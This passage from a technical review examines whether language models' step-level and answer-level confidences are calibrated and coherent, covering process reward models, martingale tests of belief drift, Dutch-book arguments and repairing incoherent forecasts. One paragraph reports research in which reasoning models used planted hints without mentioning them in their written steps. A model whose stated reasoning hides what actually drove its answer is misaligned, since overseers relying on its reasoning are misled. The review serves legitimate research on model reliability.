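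The product's success on ALFWorld had little to do with confidence. When Matsnev replaced the stated confidences with random numbers, the product still had an AUC of 0.92 for the first prompt and 0.94 for the second. Ranking runs by 1 divided by their length gave higher AUCs, 0.96 and 0.98. Failed runs were longer than successful ones, and a product shrinks with every factor below 1, so the score mostly reflected how many steps the agent had taken.

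Matsnev's formula multiplies the step scores and takes a root that depends on the number of steps. The result is a geometric mean, which should remove most of the effect of length. But the reported results fit a plain product better. Random step scores had a Brier score of 0.557 on runs that succeeded 57.5% of the time, which requires nearly all the combined scores to be close to zero. The geometric mean of many random numbers between 0 and 1 would be close to 0.37, giving a Brier score of about 0.29.

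None of the rules made the confidences trustworthy as probabilities. With the last confidence as the score, GPT-5.1 was overconfident on every set of tasks and with every prompt, and its calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. A score can have a high AUC in the table despite such errors.

### Learning the chance of a first mistake

Some developers choose the rule before they train the scorer, so that its step scores have the meaning the rule requires. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, call their version Conditional Reward Modeling. Their scorer predicts a hazard h(t), the probability that step t puts the solution into a state from which it can no longer reach the right answer, given that no earlier step did. With T steps, the answer's probability is:

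P(answer correct) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

This is the product of conditional scores from the school example, where the hazards are 0.05, 0.10, 0, 0 and 0.05. By definition, a slip that the model could still fix doesn't count as a wrong state. The model therefore can't recover from a wrong state, so the product is exact.

Training adjusts the hazards to reduce a penalty. If the answer is right, the penalty is −ln P, where P is the product above. With P = 0.81, it is 0.21. If the answer is wrong, two penalties apply. The first is −ln(1 − P), which pushes P down but does not depend on which step was wrong. The second is the negative logarithm of the probability that the first mistake occurs at the labeled step. If that is step 2, the probability is 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, since step 1 has to be right and step 2 wrong. The penalties are then 1.67 and 2.35, and training would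 raise the hazard at step 2 the most.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method by sampling up to 128 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems and keeping the highest-scoring one. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with scorers built on a small Qwen2.5 model.

| Way of choosing | 8 samples | 32 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 46.2 | 45.2 | 44.8 |
| Ordinary process reward model | 54.2 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
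| Conditional Reward Modeling | 53.0 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| The same, without the penalty for locating the mistake | 47.0 | 41.6 | 38.2 |
| At least one sample is right | 73.8 | 84.6 | 90.2 |

The scorer beats an ordinary process reward model by two percentage points, or ten problems, at 128 samples, and the closest of the other methods scored 55.8%. Removing the penalty that uses labels for the first mistake has a much larger effect. Without it, the scorer's choices got worse as the number of samples grew, and it ended below a majority vote. Its formula still linked the steps to the answer correctly, so the formula alone wasn't enough. Using the first-mistake labels for a tenth of the data raised the result at 128 samples from 38.2% to 47.6%.

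The link also helped when the researchers used step scores as rewards to train a reasoning model. With two other kinds of process reward model, the reward kept rising while the text became long and repetitive and accuracy fell. Conditional Reward Modeling avoided this problem, probably because its reward for a step, ln(1 − h(t)), is never above zero, so extra steps can't increase the total.

The answer's probability is calculated from the hazards, so it is coherent with them. Zhang and colleagues' main experiments measure how well the scores work for picking and ranking solutions and for training, so they don't show whether the scores are calibrated.

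### Treating scores as evidence

The methods so far treat a step's score as a probability, even though models often output nearly the same high number for everything. Another approach is to treat the score as evidence of whether the step is correct. *Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought*, by Saravanakumar, Wesenie and colleagues, does this with a hidden Markov model. Each step has a hidden state, correct or incorrect, and the probability of each state depends on the state of the previous step. The step's score is an observation that is more likely in one state than in the other.

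Suppose step 1 is certainly correct. A step after a correct one is correct 95% of the time, and a step after an incorrect one 10% of the time. The scorer gives low confidence to 20% of correct steps and 70% of incorrect ones. If step 2 gets low confidence, the probability that it is correct falls from 0.95 to:

(0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.7) = 0.84

If step 3 gets low confidence too, the probability that it is correct is only 0.56, because a mistake in step 2 would probably have made step 3 wrong as well. The low confidence in step 3 also reduces the probability that step 2 is correct from 0.84 to 0.65. The forward-backward algorithm calculates these probabilities for a whole trace by going through it once in each direction.

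On GSM8K and MATH, Saravanakumar and colleagues report that their method's calibration error was 76% lower than that of the best simple rule they compared. Few other results concern calibration directly. The 76% is relative, so it could mean a fall from 0.25 to 0.06 or from 0.05 to 0.01. The method also raised accuracy by 14.7 percentage points when it used the probabilities to decide where the model should reconsider its work, but this took twice as many tokens, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning.

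Kim, Falet and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, also give each step a hidden variable for whether it is correct. They search for likely combinations of correct and incorrect steps, because calculating the probability of every combination would take too long.

### Allowing for recovery

A reasoning model often notices a mistake and corrects it, so a wrong step needn't doom the answer. In Gan and colleagues' method, Reasoning State Propagation, a solution is valid if it contains no unresolved mistake. For each step, the scorer predicts a break probability a(t), the chance that the step makes a valid solution invalid, and a repair probability b(t), the chance that it makes an invalid one valid again. If p(t) is the probability that the solution is valid after step t, then:

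p(t) = p(t − 1) × (1 − a(t)) + (1 − p(t − 1)) × b(t)

If every repair probability is zero, this reduces to the product used in Conditional Reward Modeling. In the school example, p is 0.855 after step 3. If the model also rechecks its earlier work at step 4, with a 30% chance of fixing any mistake, p rises to 0.855 + 0.145 × 0.3 = 0.90. The 5% risk of error at step 5 then lowers p to 0.85, compared with 0.81 without the recheck. The last-score rule is correct here because the last value of p is the score for the answer.

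Gan and colleagues trained the scorer on human labels for steps and on a larger set of solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was right. They had it choose among 8 to 128 solutions from each of six models, and its choices were right 74.4% of the time on average. Conditional Reward Modeling scored 73.4% when they adapted it to use both kinds of data, and 72.1% with the step labels alone.

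Setting the repair probabilities to zero reduced the result by only 0.8 points, but by 3.3 points when the scorer was used to choose among unfinished solutions during a search. The larger drop is plausible because later steps may still repair a mistake in an unfinished solution, while the outcome of a finished one is already settled.

Training on final answers alone did almost as well as the full method at choosing among finished solutions, scoring 74.2%. But that version scored 9.6 points lower on ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in steps. A scorer's success at choosing good answers is therefore weak evidence that its step probabilities are right.

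### Measurements on agents

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, measured how errors at different steps are related and whether agents' confidence can be read as a probability of success. They also proved that multiplying calibrated step probabilities can give a badly calibrated probability for the whole run.

They first tested chains of questions and found a small positive correlation between step errors in one of four conditions, where the chain shared its context. The interval barely excluded zero, and with four conditions tested, the result could easily be due to chance. The evidence was stronger in ALFWorld, where an agent could take up to 50 steps and the researchers could label each one exactly. In both models they tested, a step was more likely to succeed if all the earlier ones had, and the intervals excluded zero. After the first few steps,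 the product of the marginal step probabilities was always below the actual chance that every step so far had succeeded. The same happened with the local scores in the school example. Positively correlated errors make the product too low, so a product that is too high must have another cause, such as inflated confidence in the steps.

To test stated confidence, Lin and colleagues had a Qwen2.5 model from 2024 answer 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents. The model could search for documents and had at most six steps. At each step it stated its confidence in the current action and the probability that its final answer would be right. The researchers compared these numbers with a baseline that used only the step number and estimated the chance of success from how often other runs succeeded after reaching that step.

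| Estimate of success | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability of success | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| The same, recalibrated on other runs | 0.028 | 0.229 | 0.588 |
| Running product of step confidences | 0.084 | 0.226 | 0.630 |
| Step number alone | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |

Lower calibration errors and Brier scores are better. The stated probabilities were no more accurate than always answering 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent, because the baseline had learned from the outcomes of other runs and the agent hadn't. Recalibration removed this disadvantage and brought the agent's Brier score level with the baseline's.

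The running product ranked runs best among the estimates a live system could use. Its AUC was higher than the step number's, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Its Brier score, which measures the accuracy of the probabilities, was also better, but by too little to distinguish from chance.

Lin and colleagues repeated the test with a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it did no better against the step-number baseline. Its stated probability and its running product both had Brier scores about 0.05 worse than the baseline's, and these differences remained significant after the correction.

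The overall calibration error of 0.125 also hides two larger errors in opposite directions. On average, the stated probability was 17 percentage points below the success rate at the first step and 32 points above it at the sixth. The reported figures imply that the agent's average stated probability hardly changed, from about 49% at the first step to about 45% at the sixth. But 66% of all runs succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the sixth step. The agent's stated probabilities evidently didn't reflect the lower success rate of long searches.

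Only 15 runs got that far, so the size of the last gap is uncertain. The difference is still clear when the steps are grouped, with confidence 10 points too low in early steps and 29 points too high in late ones. Recalibrating all steps together reduced the overall error to 0.028, which looks almost perfect, but late overconfidence barely changed because most of the data came from early steps.

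## How confidence in the answer changes during reasoning

A model's confidence in an answer can rise or fall as it reasons, but a coherent reasoner can't expect it to move in a particular direction on average. Suppose someone asks a model whether a novelist was born in Ireland, and the model expects to write one of two traces. With probability 0.6 it will recall a childhood in Dublin, and its confidence in Ireland will become 0.9. With probability 0.4 it will recall only a school in Toronto, and its confidence will become 0.4. Its confidence before it starts should then be:

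0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

The law of total probability implies that a reasoner's current confidence should equal the average of the confidences it might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Statisticians call this the martingale property. It allows large changes, provided that the expected rises and falls cancel. For example, a 60% chance of gaining 0.20 balances a 40% chance of losing 0.30.

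A reasoner who breaks the rule is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose the second trace would leave the model's confidence at 0.6 instead of 0.4, so that the average is 0.78, but its current confidence is still 0.70. A bettor pays the model 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the author was born in Ireland. The bettor also sells the model, for 18 cents, a ticket that pays 30 cents if the model writes the first trace. After the trace, the bettor sells the first ticket back at the model's new price. If the model wrote the first trace, that price is 90 cents and the bettor gains 20 + 18 − 30 = 8 cents. If it wrote the second, the price is 60 cents and the bettor gains 18 − 10 = 8 cents.

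As a coherent model reasons, its confidence in a fixed claim stays the same on average, but its confidence in whichever answer currently looks best can rise. The coherent model described earlier gave Ireland 0.64 because it split its probability between two possible authors of a novel. With probability 0.6, it settles on the author for whom the best answer is Canada, at 0.6. With probability 0.4, it settles on the other author, and the best answer is Ireland, at 1. Its confidence in its best answer therefore rises from 0.64 to 0.76 on average, while its confidence in Ireland still averages 0.64. Before reasoning, it should give 0.64 to Ireland and 0.76 to its final answer being right.

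### Answers with and without reasoning

Sampling agreement has the martingale property automatically. If a model writes the Dublin trace 60% of the time and the Toronto trace 40% of the time, and answers "Ireland" in 90% of cases after the first and 40% after the second, then 70% of all its sampled answers will be "Ireland". This holds however badly the model reasons, because the 70% is calculated from the same samples as the 90% and the 40%. The property therefore shows nothing here about whether the model's beliefs are coherent.

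The answer a model gives without reasoning comes from a different prompt, so it need not match that average. The same model might answer "Ireland" only half the time when asked to reply at once. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested models that answer questions about images in *The Cost of Reasoning*. Step-by-step prompting raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 38.1% to 46.0% on a set of expert-level questions but lowered it from 55.9% to 52.1% on questions that need general knowledge. The model evidently draws its answers from different distributions with and without step-by-step prompting.

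If a model quickly gives 50% to an answer about who the author is, then averages 70% after reasoning, its beliefs are incoherent only if it could have known where its reasoning would lead. A limited reasoner often can't know that, so a mismatch on one question is weaker evidence of incoherence than a difference in a predictable direction across many questions.

### Do models entrench their first belief?

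*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether confidence moves in a predictable direction during reasoning. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 reasoned about yes/no questions about forecasts from prediction sites, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and the acceptance of papers at a machine learning conference. A judging model, usually GPT-4o, then read each trace and estimated the probability of "yes" before the first step and after every later one.

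The researchers fitted a straight line that predicts the change in belief from the belief before it:

change = M × earlier belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero for a coherent reasoner. With M = 0.1, a belief of 0.8 rises by 0.05 more on average than a belief of 0.3. He and colleagues call a positive slope belief entrenchment because high beliefs then tend to rise relative to low ones.

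For step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.10 for disputed opinions. For paper reviews, He and colleagues report 0.086, which matches the average of the absolute values, but the signed average is 0.057. The negative scores all came from a prompt to argue only for the model's existing belief.

These slopes describe a single step, and their effects can add up over many steps. If beliefs move away from 0.5 at a constant rate, ten steps with a slope of 0.037 would take a belief from 0.60 to 0.64, and ten with a slope of 0.10 would take it to 0.76. DeepSeek R1, which had been trained to reason at length, entrenched its beliefs less than the other models did. Having two copies of a model debate also reduced entrenchment. In debates about forecasts, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero,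 and 12 were negative.

GPT-4o, the judging model, was instructed to give its own belief as an independent observer, so the score measures how a trace changes a reader's belief, which may differ from how the reasoner's confidence changes. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at about 0.75 to 0.78 with those of other judging models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people who each rated about 20 questions. But one-sided text could sway all of these raters.

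A positive slope could also arise because first beliefs are too cautious and good reasoning moves them away from 0.5, in which case accuracy should improve. He and colleagues found the opposite association in forecasting, where combinations with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. For step-by-step reasoning, the Brier score was slightly better than that of always answering 50% at a Martingale Score of 0, and slightly worse at 0.04. The association remained after they controlled for the model, the prompt and the reasoning method, but they didn't establish it for paper reviews.

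A score of zero doesn't prove coherence. If a model's belief in "yes" rose by 0.1 on every question, the constant in the formula would account for the whole change and the slope would be zero, even though the rise was perfectly predictable. Checking the martingale property therefore requires looking at the average change as well as the slope.

### Answering the same question repeatedly

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions so that they could read the exact probability of each option from the model's output, without a judging model. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, to answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers kept in the text. If all the answers express one belief, an option's probability for the next answer should equal its average probability for an answer several places later.

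The model's average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers into the prompt removed most of the drift, as did training the model to make its next prediction match its average prediction a few answers later. Kim and colleagues point out that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

When a model answers the same question repeatedly, its earlier answers add no new facts or calculations. A sampled "B" gives the model some information about its own uncertainty but none about the question. The model's predictions can still drift between the first answer and the sixth, because these are separate pieces of text and nothing forces the model to predict them alike. In a chain of reasoning, a step may supply a real reason to change the answer, so researchers have to separate justified changes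 in confidence from predictable ones.

Stabilising the model's beliefs also didn't necessarily improve its calibration. On a set of common-sense questions, the model was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time when it answered repeatedly without sampled answers in the prompt. With five sampled answers in the prompt, accuracy returned to 78%, but calibration error was 0.197, compared with 0.107 for direct answers. Training reduced the error to 0.067 with the same number of sampled answers, so the effect of stabilising beliefs depended on the method.

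### Calibration at different points in a trace

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, reports that a model's confidence became less well calibrated as its reasoning progressed. A small Qwen2.5 model attempted 300 GSM8K problems, and Zhao used the token probabilities in each step to predict whether the final answer would be right. The calibration error of these predictions rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth.

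The calibration error probably rises at later steps more because of which problems have long solutions than because of the steps themselves. Zhao's formula put confidence at the first step between 0.802 and 0.818 for every problem, and average confidence hardly changed later, so the error at each step is roughly the gap between 0.81 and the model's accuracy on the solutions that reach it. All 300 solutions had a first step, and 63% were right. Only 25 or 42 had an eighth (two tables in the paper disagree), and an error of 0.312 implies that about half of those were right. Long solutions fail more often, much as the agents' long searches did, so the error can rise even if no single solution becomes worse calibrated. Following the same solutions from start to finish would separate this effect from any change in calibration within a solution.

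Zhao got a more useful signal by sampling five completions from the end of each step and measuring the spread of their answers. On all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, the model was right 93.2% of the time when the spread never increased and 81.7% when it did. On 500 harder problems from MATH, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%. An increase is evidence that the answer may be wrong, but it doesn't show that the model is incoherent, because a coherent reasoner can also become less certain at a step, for example when it discovers a complication.

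Training also affects where in a trace confidence is informative. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained one Qwen2.5 model in three ways on the same mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated correct solutions by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it was rewarded for right final answers. In on-policy distillation, it wrote its own solutions while the larger model supplied a target for every token. Their confidence score measures how strongly the model favours a few next tokens. The score can rank problems or solutions, but because it isn't a probability, it can't show whether the model is calibrated or has the martingale property.

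The table gives averages over four sets of problems. The AUC measures how well the score before reasoning ranked solved problems above unsolved ones. The last two columns give the percentage of problems solved by voting among all sampled solutions and among only the most confident tenth.

| Training | AUC before reasoning | Vote among all | Vote among most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.594 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
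| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5 | 53.5 |

After reinforcement learning, the confidence score was misleading before reasoning but helped to choose among finished solutions. After distillation, the score was useful before reasoning but misleading for choosing among finished solutions, because wrong solutions had higher scores than right ones late in the trace. After supervised fine-tuning, the gap between right and wrong solutions stayed fairly steady, which made the score useful for stopping bad solutions early.

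Li and colleagues then used only the part of each trace where the score seemed reliable. Using the last 40% raised the reinforcement-learning model's result from 62.8% to 63.3%. Using the first 60% raised the distilled model's result from 53.5% to 55.0%, which was still below the result of an ordinary vote. They chose these ranges by looking at one of the four problem sets, so the averages include data used to make that choice. Two of the sets have only 30 problems each.

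### Separate targets before and after reasoning

The confidence a model states before reasoning is an estimate of the chance that it will solve the problem, while the confidence it states afterwards is an estimate of the chance that the particular answer it gave is right. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state both, with a separate target for each.

During training, the model attempts each problem 32 times. If 24 attempts succeed, the target before reasoning is 24/32 = 0.75 on every attempt, and the target after reasoning is 1 for the 24 right answers and 0 for the eight wrong ones. The targets after reasoning also average 0.75, so a model that predicted both targets as well as possible would have the martingale property.

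The trained models didn't always reach that point. Finlay and colleagues report average confidence separately for right and wrong answers. Weighting those figures by accuracy gives the overall averages below for the models with 7 and 30 billion parameters.

| Questions | 7B before | 7B after | 7B accuracy | 30B before | 30B after | 30B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
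| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| TriviaQA | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| SimpleQA | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The smaller model came close to the martingale property on mathematics. The larger model's confidence started near 0.9 on every task and then fell by an average of 10 to 43 percentage points. Someone who had noticed this pattern could have predicted the fall on science questions and started at 0.59 instead. The later confidence was also much closer to the model's accuracy, so in this case the incoherence came mainly from the confidence stated before reasoning.

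The later number depended on the individual answer. On mathematics, the larger model's confidence fell by 0.07 for right answers and by 0.27 for wrong ones. Its calibration error afterwards was 0.022, though the researchers had used the same test problems to choose which version of the model to report. When they swapped the two targets, the error rose to 0.087 on mathematics and from 0.025 to 0.143 on science questions. For the smaller model, swapping made no clear difference on mathematics but increased the error on the other three sets.

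### Confidence that rises for wrong answers too

Token-based confidence behaves differently from stated confidence after a model writes out its reasoning. Welch and colleagues found that the probability of the answer's tokens usually rose with reasoning, and by about as much for wrong answers as for right ones. In one of their examples, the model measures an object as 3 inches long when the correct answer is 2, and its confidence in "3" rises steeply as the trace converges on that number.

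A reasoner's confidence in its best answer should rise on average, so a rise alone isn't incoherent. But if the rise is the same whether or not the answer is right, it adds no information about correctness. The likely cause is that once a trace contains "so the length is 3 inches", the model is almost certain to answer "3" next, whether or not the object is 3 inches long.

To test whether confidence rises during reasoning because the trace mentions the final answer, Welch and colleagues masked those mentions and measured the answer's probability again. On 3,900 general-knowledge questions, the rank correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.375 without reasoning and 0.115 with it. Masking the answer brought the correlation back up to 0.378, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.161. Confidence was lower on longer traces, so length can't explain the rise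 in confidence.

When Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned in steps on visual mathematics problems, the rank correlation between sampling agreement and correctness rose from 0.261 to 0.542, while the correlation between the answer's token probability and correctness fell from 0.284 to 0.170. Reasoning also improved the calibration of sampling agreement in all 16 combinations of model and dataset that were also tested without reasoning. Anyone comparing step-level and answer-level probabilities should therefore avoid measuring the answer's token probability after a trace that already states the answer.

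### When the written steps don't produce the answer

Any comparison of steps and answers is open to the objection that the model may not have reached its answer through the written steps. Researchers call such reasoning unfaithful. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in the written steps in only 25% of these cases on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. In the remaining cases, the steps contained other reasons for an answer that depended on the hint.

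A model may also settle on its answer before it writes the steps. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut traces short and made an older model answer immediately. On some tasks it nearly always gave the same answer as after the full trace, but on others the answer often changed. In Welch and colleagues' results on visual mathematics, the answer's probability kept rising as the trace went on, which suggests that the answer isn't always fixed from the start. Reasoning also made the model more accurate on these problems, so writing the steps must have had some effect. When the model had to name a pet's breed from a photo, accuracy fell with reasoning from 79.3% to 76.2%, and the written steps may have contributed little.

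Sometimes the gap between steps and answer is visible in the text. Finlay and colleagues print a trace about a flu outbreak in which one person's infection leads to 196 cases after two rounds. The model sets up the wrong equation, finds that neither 13 nor 14 solves it, and answers 14 anyway, though the right answer is 13. Its confidence fell from 0.80 to 0.30. The drop was sensible because the answer didn't follow from anything the model had written.

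When reasoning is unfaithful, a mismatch between step and answer probabilities may not show that the model combined its steps badly, because it may not have combined them at all. In the novel question at the start, the model gave its two steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 but its answer 0.95. It may have had a strong memory that the novel's author was Irish and written the steps afterwards as an explanation. The 0.95 would then come from the memory, and the 0.8 from judging a step that played no part in the answer.

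The three numbers still can't all be right, because they are about the same author and the same country. The upper limit on the answer's probability, 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.82, follows from what the claims mean, however the model arrived at its numbers. A bettor could exploit the numbers without knowing how the model reasoned. If the memory is good evidence for Ireland, it is also evidence about the second step, whose probability should rise to at least 0.944 if the author's probability stays at 0.9.

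A low probability for a step can conflict with a high probability for the answer only if the two claims are logically connected. There is no conflict if "this step is correct" means that the step is the model's real reason for its answer, or if the step is irrelevant to the answer. To find out why two connected probabilities conflict, a researcher has to intervene on the trace. For example, if the trace names an author and then the author's country, the researcher can substitute an author the model would otherwise place in Canada and let it continue. If the model still answers "Ireland", the answer probably didn't depend on that step.

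## Making probabilities coherent, and whether that makes them more accurate

Incoherent probabilities can't all be right, and we can improve them without knowing the truth. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to "the author was born in Ireland" and 0.6 to "the author was born in Ireland and later moved to Canada". The second claim includes the first, so it can't be more probable. The nearest coherent probabilities, which minimize the sum of squared changes, are 0.55 for both. Replacing the original probabilities with these is called projection.

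The table gives the total squared error of the two probabilities before and after the repair.

| What is true | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.410 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 |
| A but not B | 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.610 | 0.2025 + 0.3025 = 0.505 |
| Not A | 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.610 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

The error falls in all three cases. De Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower total squared error whatever happens, and that no set can beat a coherent one in this way. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2009), in *Probabilistic Coherence and Proper Scoring Rules*, extended the result to every continuous proper scoring rule, one that rewards people for reporting the probabilities they actually hold.

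*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short proof that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent set reduces their total squared error. The coherent sets form a solid shape without dents, and each possible outcome is a point in it. Moving from outside the shape to its nearest point brings you closer to every point inside, including the outcome that turns out to be true. The total squared error falls by at least the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities, which in the example is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

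This guarantee depends on the square of the incoherence, so it is tiny when the incoherence is small. GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts needed changes of at most 0.2 percentage points on average to become coherent. For a forecast with that much incoherence, the guaranteed fall in average squared error is at most 0.002² = 0.000004, while the models' average errors were about 0.2.

The guarantee also covers only the total error, so individual errors can still rise. In the first row of the table, the error for "A and B" rises from 0.16 to 0.2025. The answer's error can rise too. In the novel question at the start, the model gave 0.9 to the author, 0.8 to the country given the author, and 0.95 to the answer, so it gave 0.72 to both steps being correct. The nearest coherent set has 0.857 for the author, 0.763 for both steps and 0.907 for the answer. If the answer is right, the repair makes its probability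 less accurate, and most users will look at that probability.

A coherent set of probabilities can also be much less accurate than an incoherent one. If the author was born in Canada, a model that gives 0.99 to A and 0.98 to "A and B" has a total error of 1.94, about three times that of the incoherent model in the table. Projection would not change these probabilities because they are already coherent.

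### Combining and weighting human judges

Researchers first used these ideas to combine forecasts from groups of people. Averaging the forecasts works well if each person is coherent and answers every question, but people are often incoherent or skip questions. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2008), in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, look for the coherent set of probabilities nearest to everyone's answers. Suppose one judge gives 0.5 to A and 0.6 to "A and B", and another gives 0.7 to A and skips the other question. The nearest coherent set assigns 0.6 to both A and "A and B", so the second judge's answer resolves the conflict between the first judge's answers. On real forecasts, the method's accuracy was competitive with other methods.

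Incoherence can also indicate how much a person knows. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, asked each person several related questions, made the answers coherent, and gave more weight to people whose answers had needed less repair. In two studies, repair and weighting together improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average.

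Part of the benefit of weighting by coherence comes from reducing the influence of people who say 50% when they mean they have no idea. Someone who does this for three mutually exclusive possibilities gives them a total of 150%, which is incoherent. Unlike projection, weighting is not guaranteed to help. It helps only if the more coherent judges also know more about the subject.

### Consistency checks for model forecasters

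Coherence checks are especially useful for long-range forecasts, because nobody can check the answers for years. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten checks to models from that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They measured each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee against a market maker whose payoffs depend on the logarithms of the probabilities. If a model gives p to an event and q to its complement, the violation is:

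violation = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give an inconsistency score of about 0.01, the threshold for a failed check. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 give about 0.057, although both pairs have totals that differ from 1 by 0.1. The second pair scores worse because, next to 0.89, the other probability should be closer to 0.11, about eleven times the 0.01 given.

Two of the checks match the structure of step-by-step reasoning. One takes a forecaster's probabilities for P, for Q given P, and for both P and Q, and tests whether the first two multiply to the third. The other does this for a chain of three events. Paleka and colleagues compared coherence violations with Brier scores on questions from prediction sites and questions written from news articles. In the table, a positive correlation means more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

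| Check | Prediction sites | News |
|---|---|---|
| Event and complement | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of one question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Product of two probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Product of three probabilities | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The product checks were the best guide to accuracy, better than MMLU, a general knowledge test whose error rates had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores. But the study covered only eight models, with and without step-by-step prompting, and left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%. The highest of ten correlations also tends to be partly luck. The choice of check clearly matters if models are to be weighted by coherence. On the news questions, weighting them by how well they handled complements would have favoured the less accurate ones.

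Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve a forecaster by repairing inconsistencies in its answers. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, takes a question, writes a related one such as its negation, gets GPT-4o mini's probability for each, and returns a repaired probability for the original question. It can repeat the procedure on its own repaired forecasts, up to four times. This made the forecaster more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but didn't reliably improve its consistency on other checks or its accuracy.

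This result is consistent with the theorem. If the model gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, the repair changes them to about 0.45 and 0.55. The squared error, averaged over the two statements, falls by 0.0025, which would be hard to detect with a few hundred questions. The program also returns only one of the two probabilities, and that one may have become less accurate.

Later work has mostly extended the measurements, and coherence was also linked with accuracy in Andrews and Sarkar's stock forecasts. Dragonevskiy returned to repairing incoherent probabilities, replacing a small Qwen2.5 model's probabilities for 412 statements with the nearest coherent ones. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a statement and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs that worded the same claim in two ways.

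Accuracy can fall even when squared error improves, because accuracy depends only on whether each probability is on the right side of 0.5. If a true claim gets 0.55 in one wording and 0.35 in the other, the repair gives both 0.45. The total squared error falls from 0.625 to 0.605, but the model now gets both wordings wrong instead of one.

### Training against a bettor

Repairing a model's probabilities doesn't change the model, so its probabilities will be just as incoherent on the next question. Training can instead penalise incoherence.

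Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training can't remove all incoherence. Suppose half the writers in the training text believe a claim and half deny it, and 60% of the believers write formally while 60% of the deniers write casually. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.6 in a formal context and 0.4 in a casual one. If the model traded at those probabilities, a bettor could buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 40 cents in the casual context, sell it back for 60 cents in the formal one, and keep 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data won't help, because 0.6 and 0.4 are the right predictions of what the writers would say. Style is evidence of what a writer believes, but the formality of a user's question is not evidence of whether the claim is true.

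In *Rethinking LLM Confidence* (ICML 2026 version), Matta, Naphade and Zou propose Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation, which penalises a model for the profit that a Dutch book could make from its answers to four types of related questions. They trained on coherence directly because common methods of reducing calibration error had left these violations of coherence unchanged. Their method produced more coherent probabilities than training that rewards a low Brier score on questions with known answers, both on the kinds of questions used in training and on others. This advantage doesn't show that the probabilities became more accurate, because the penalty targets coherence.

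Dragonevskiy measured accuracy too. The experiments used a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, which answered in two formats, yes/no in Russian and true/false in English. The penalty was the profit from betting on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in both formats:

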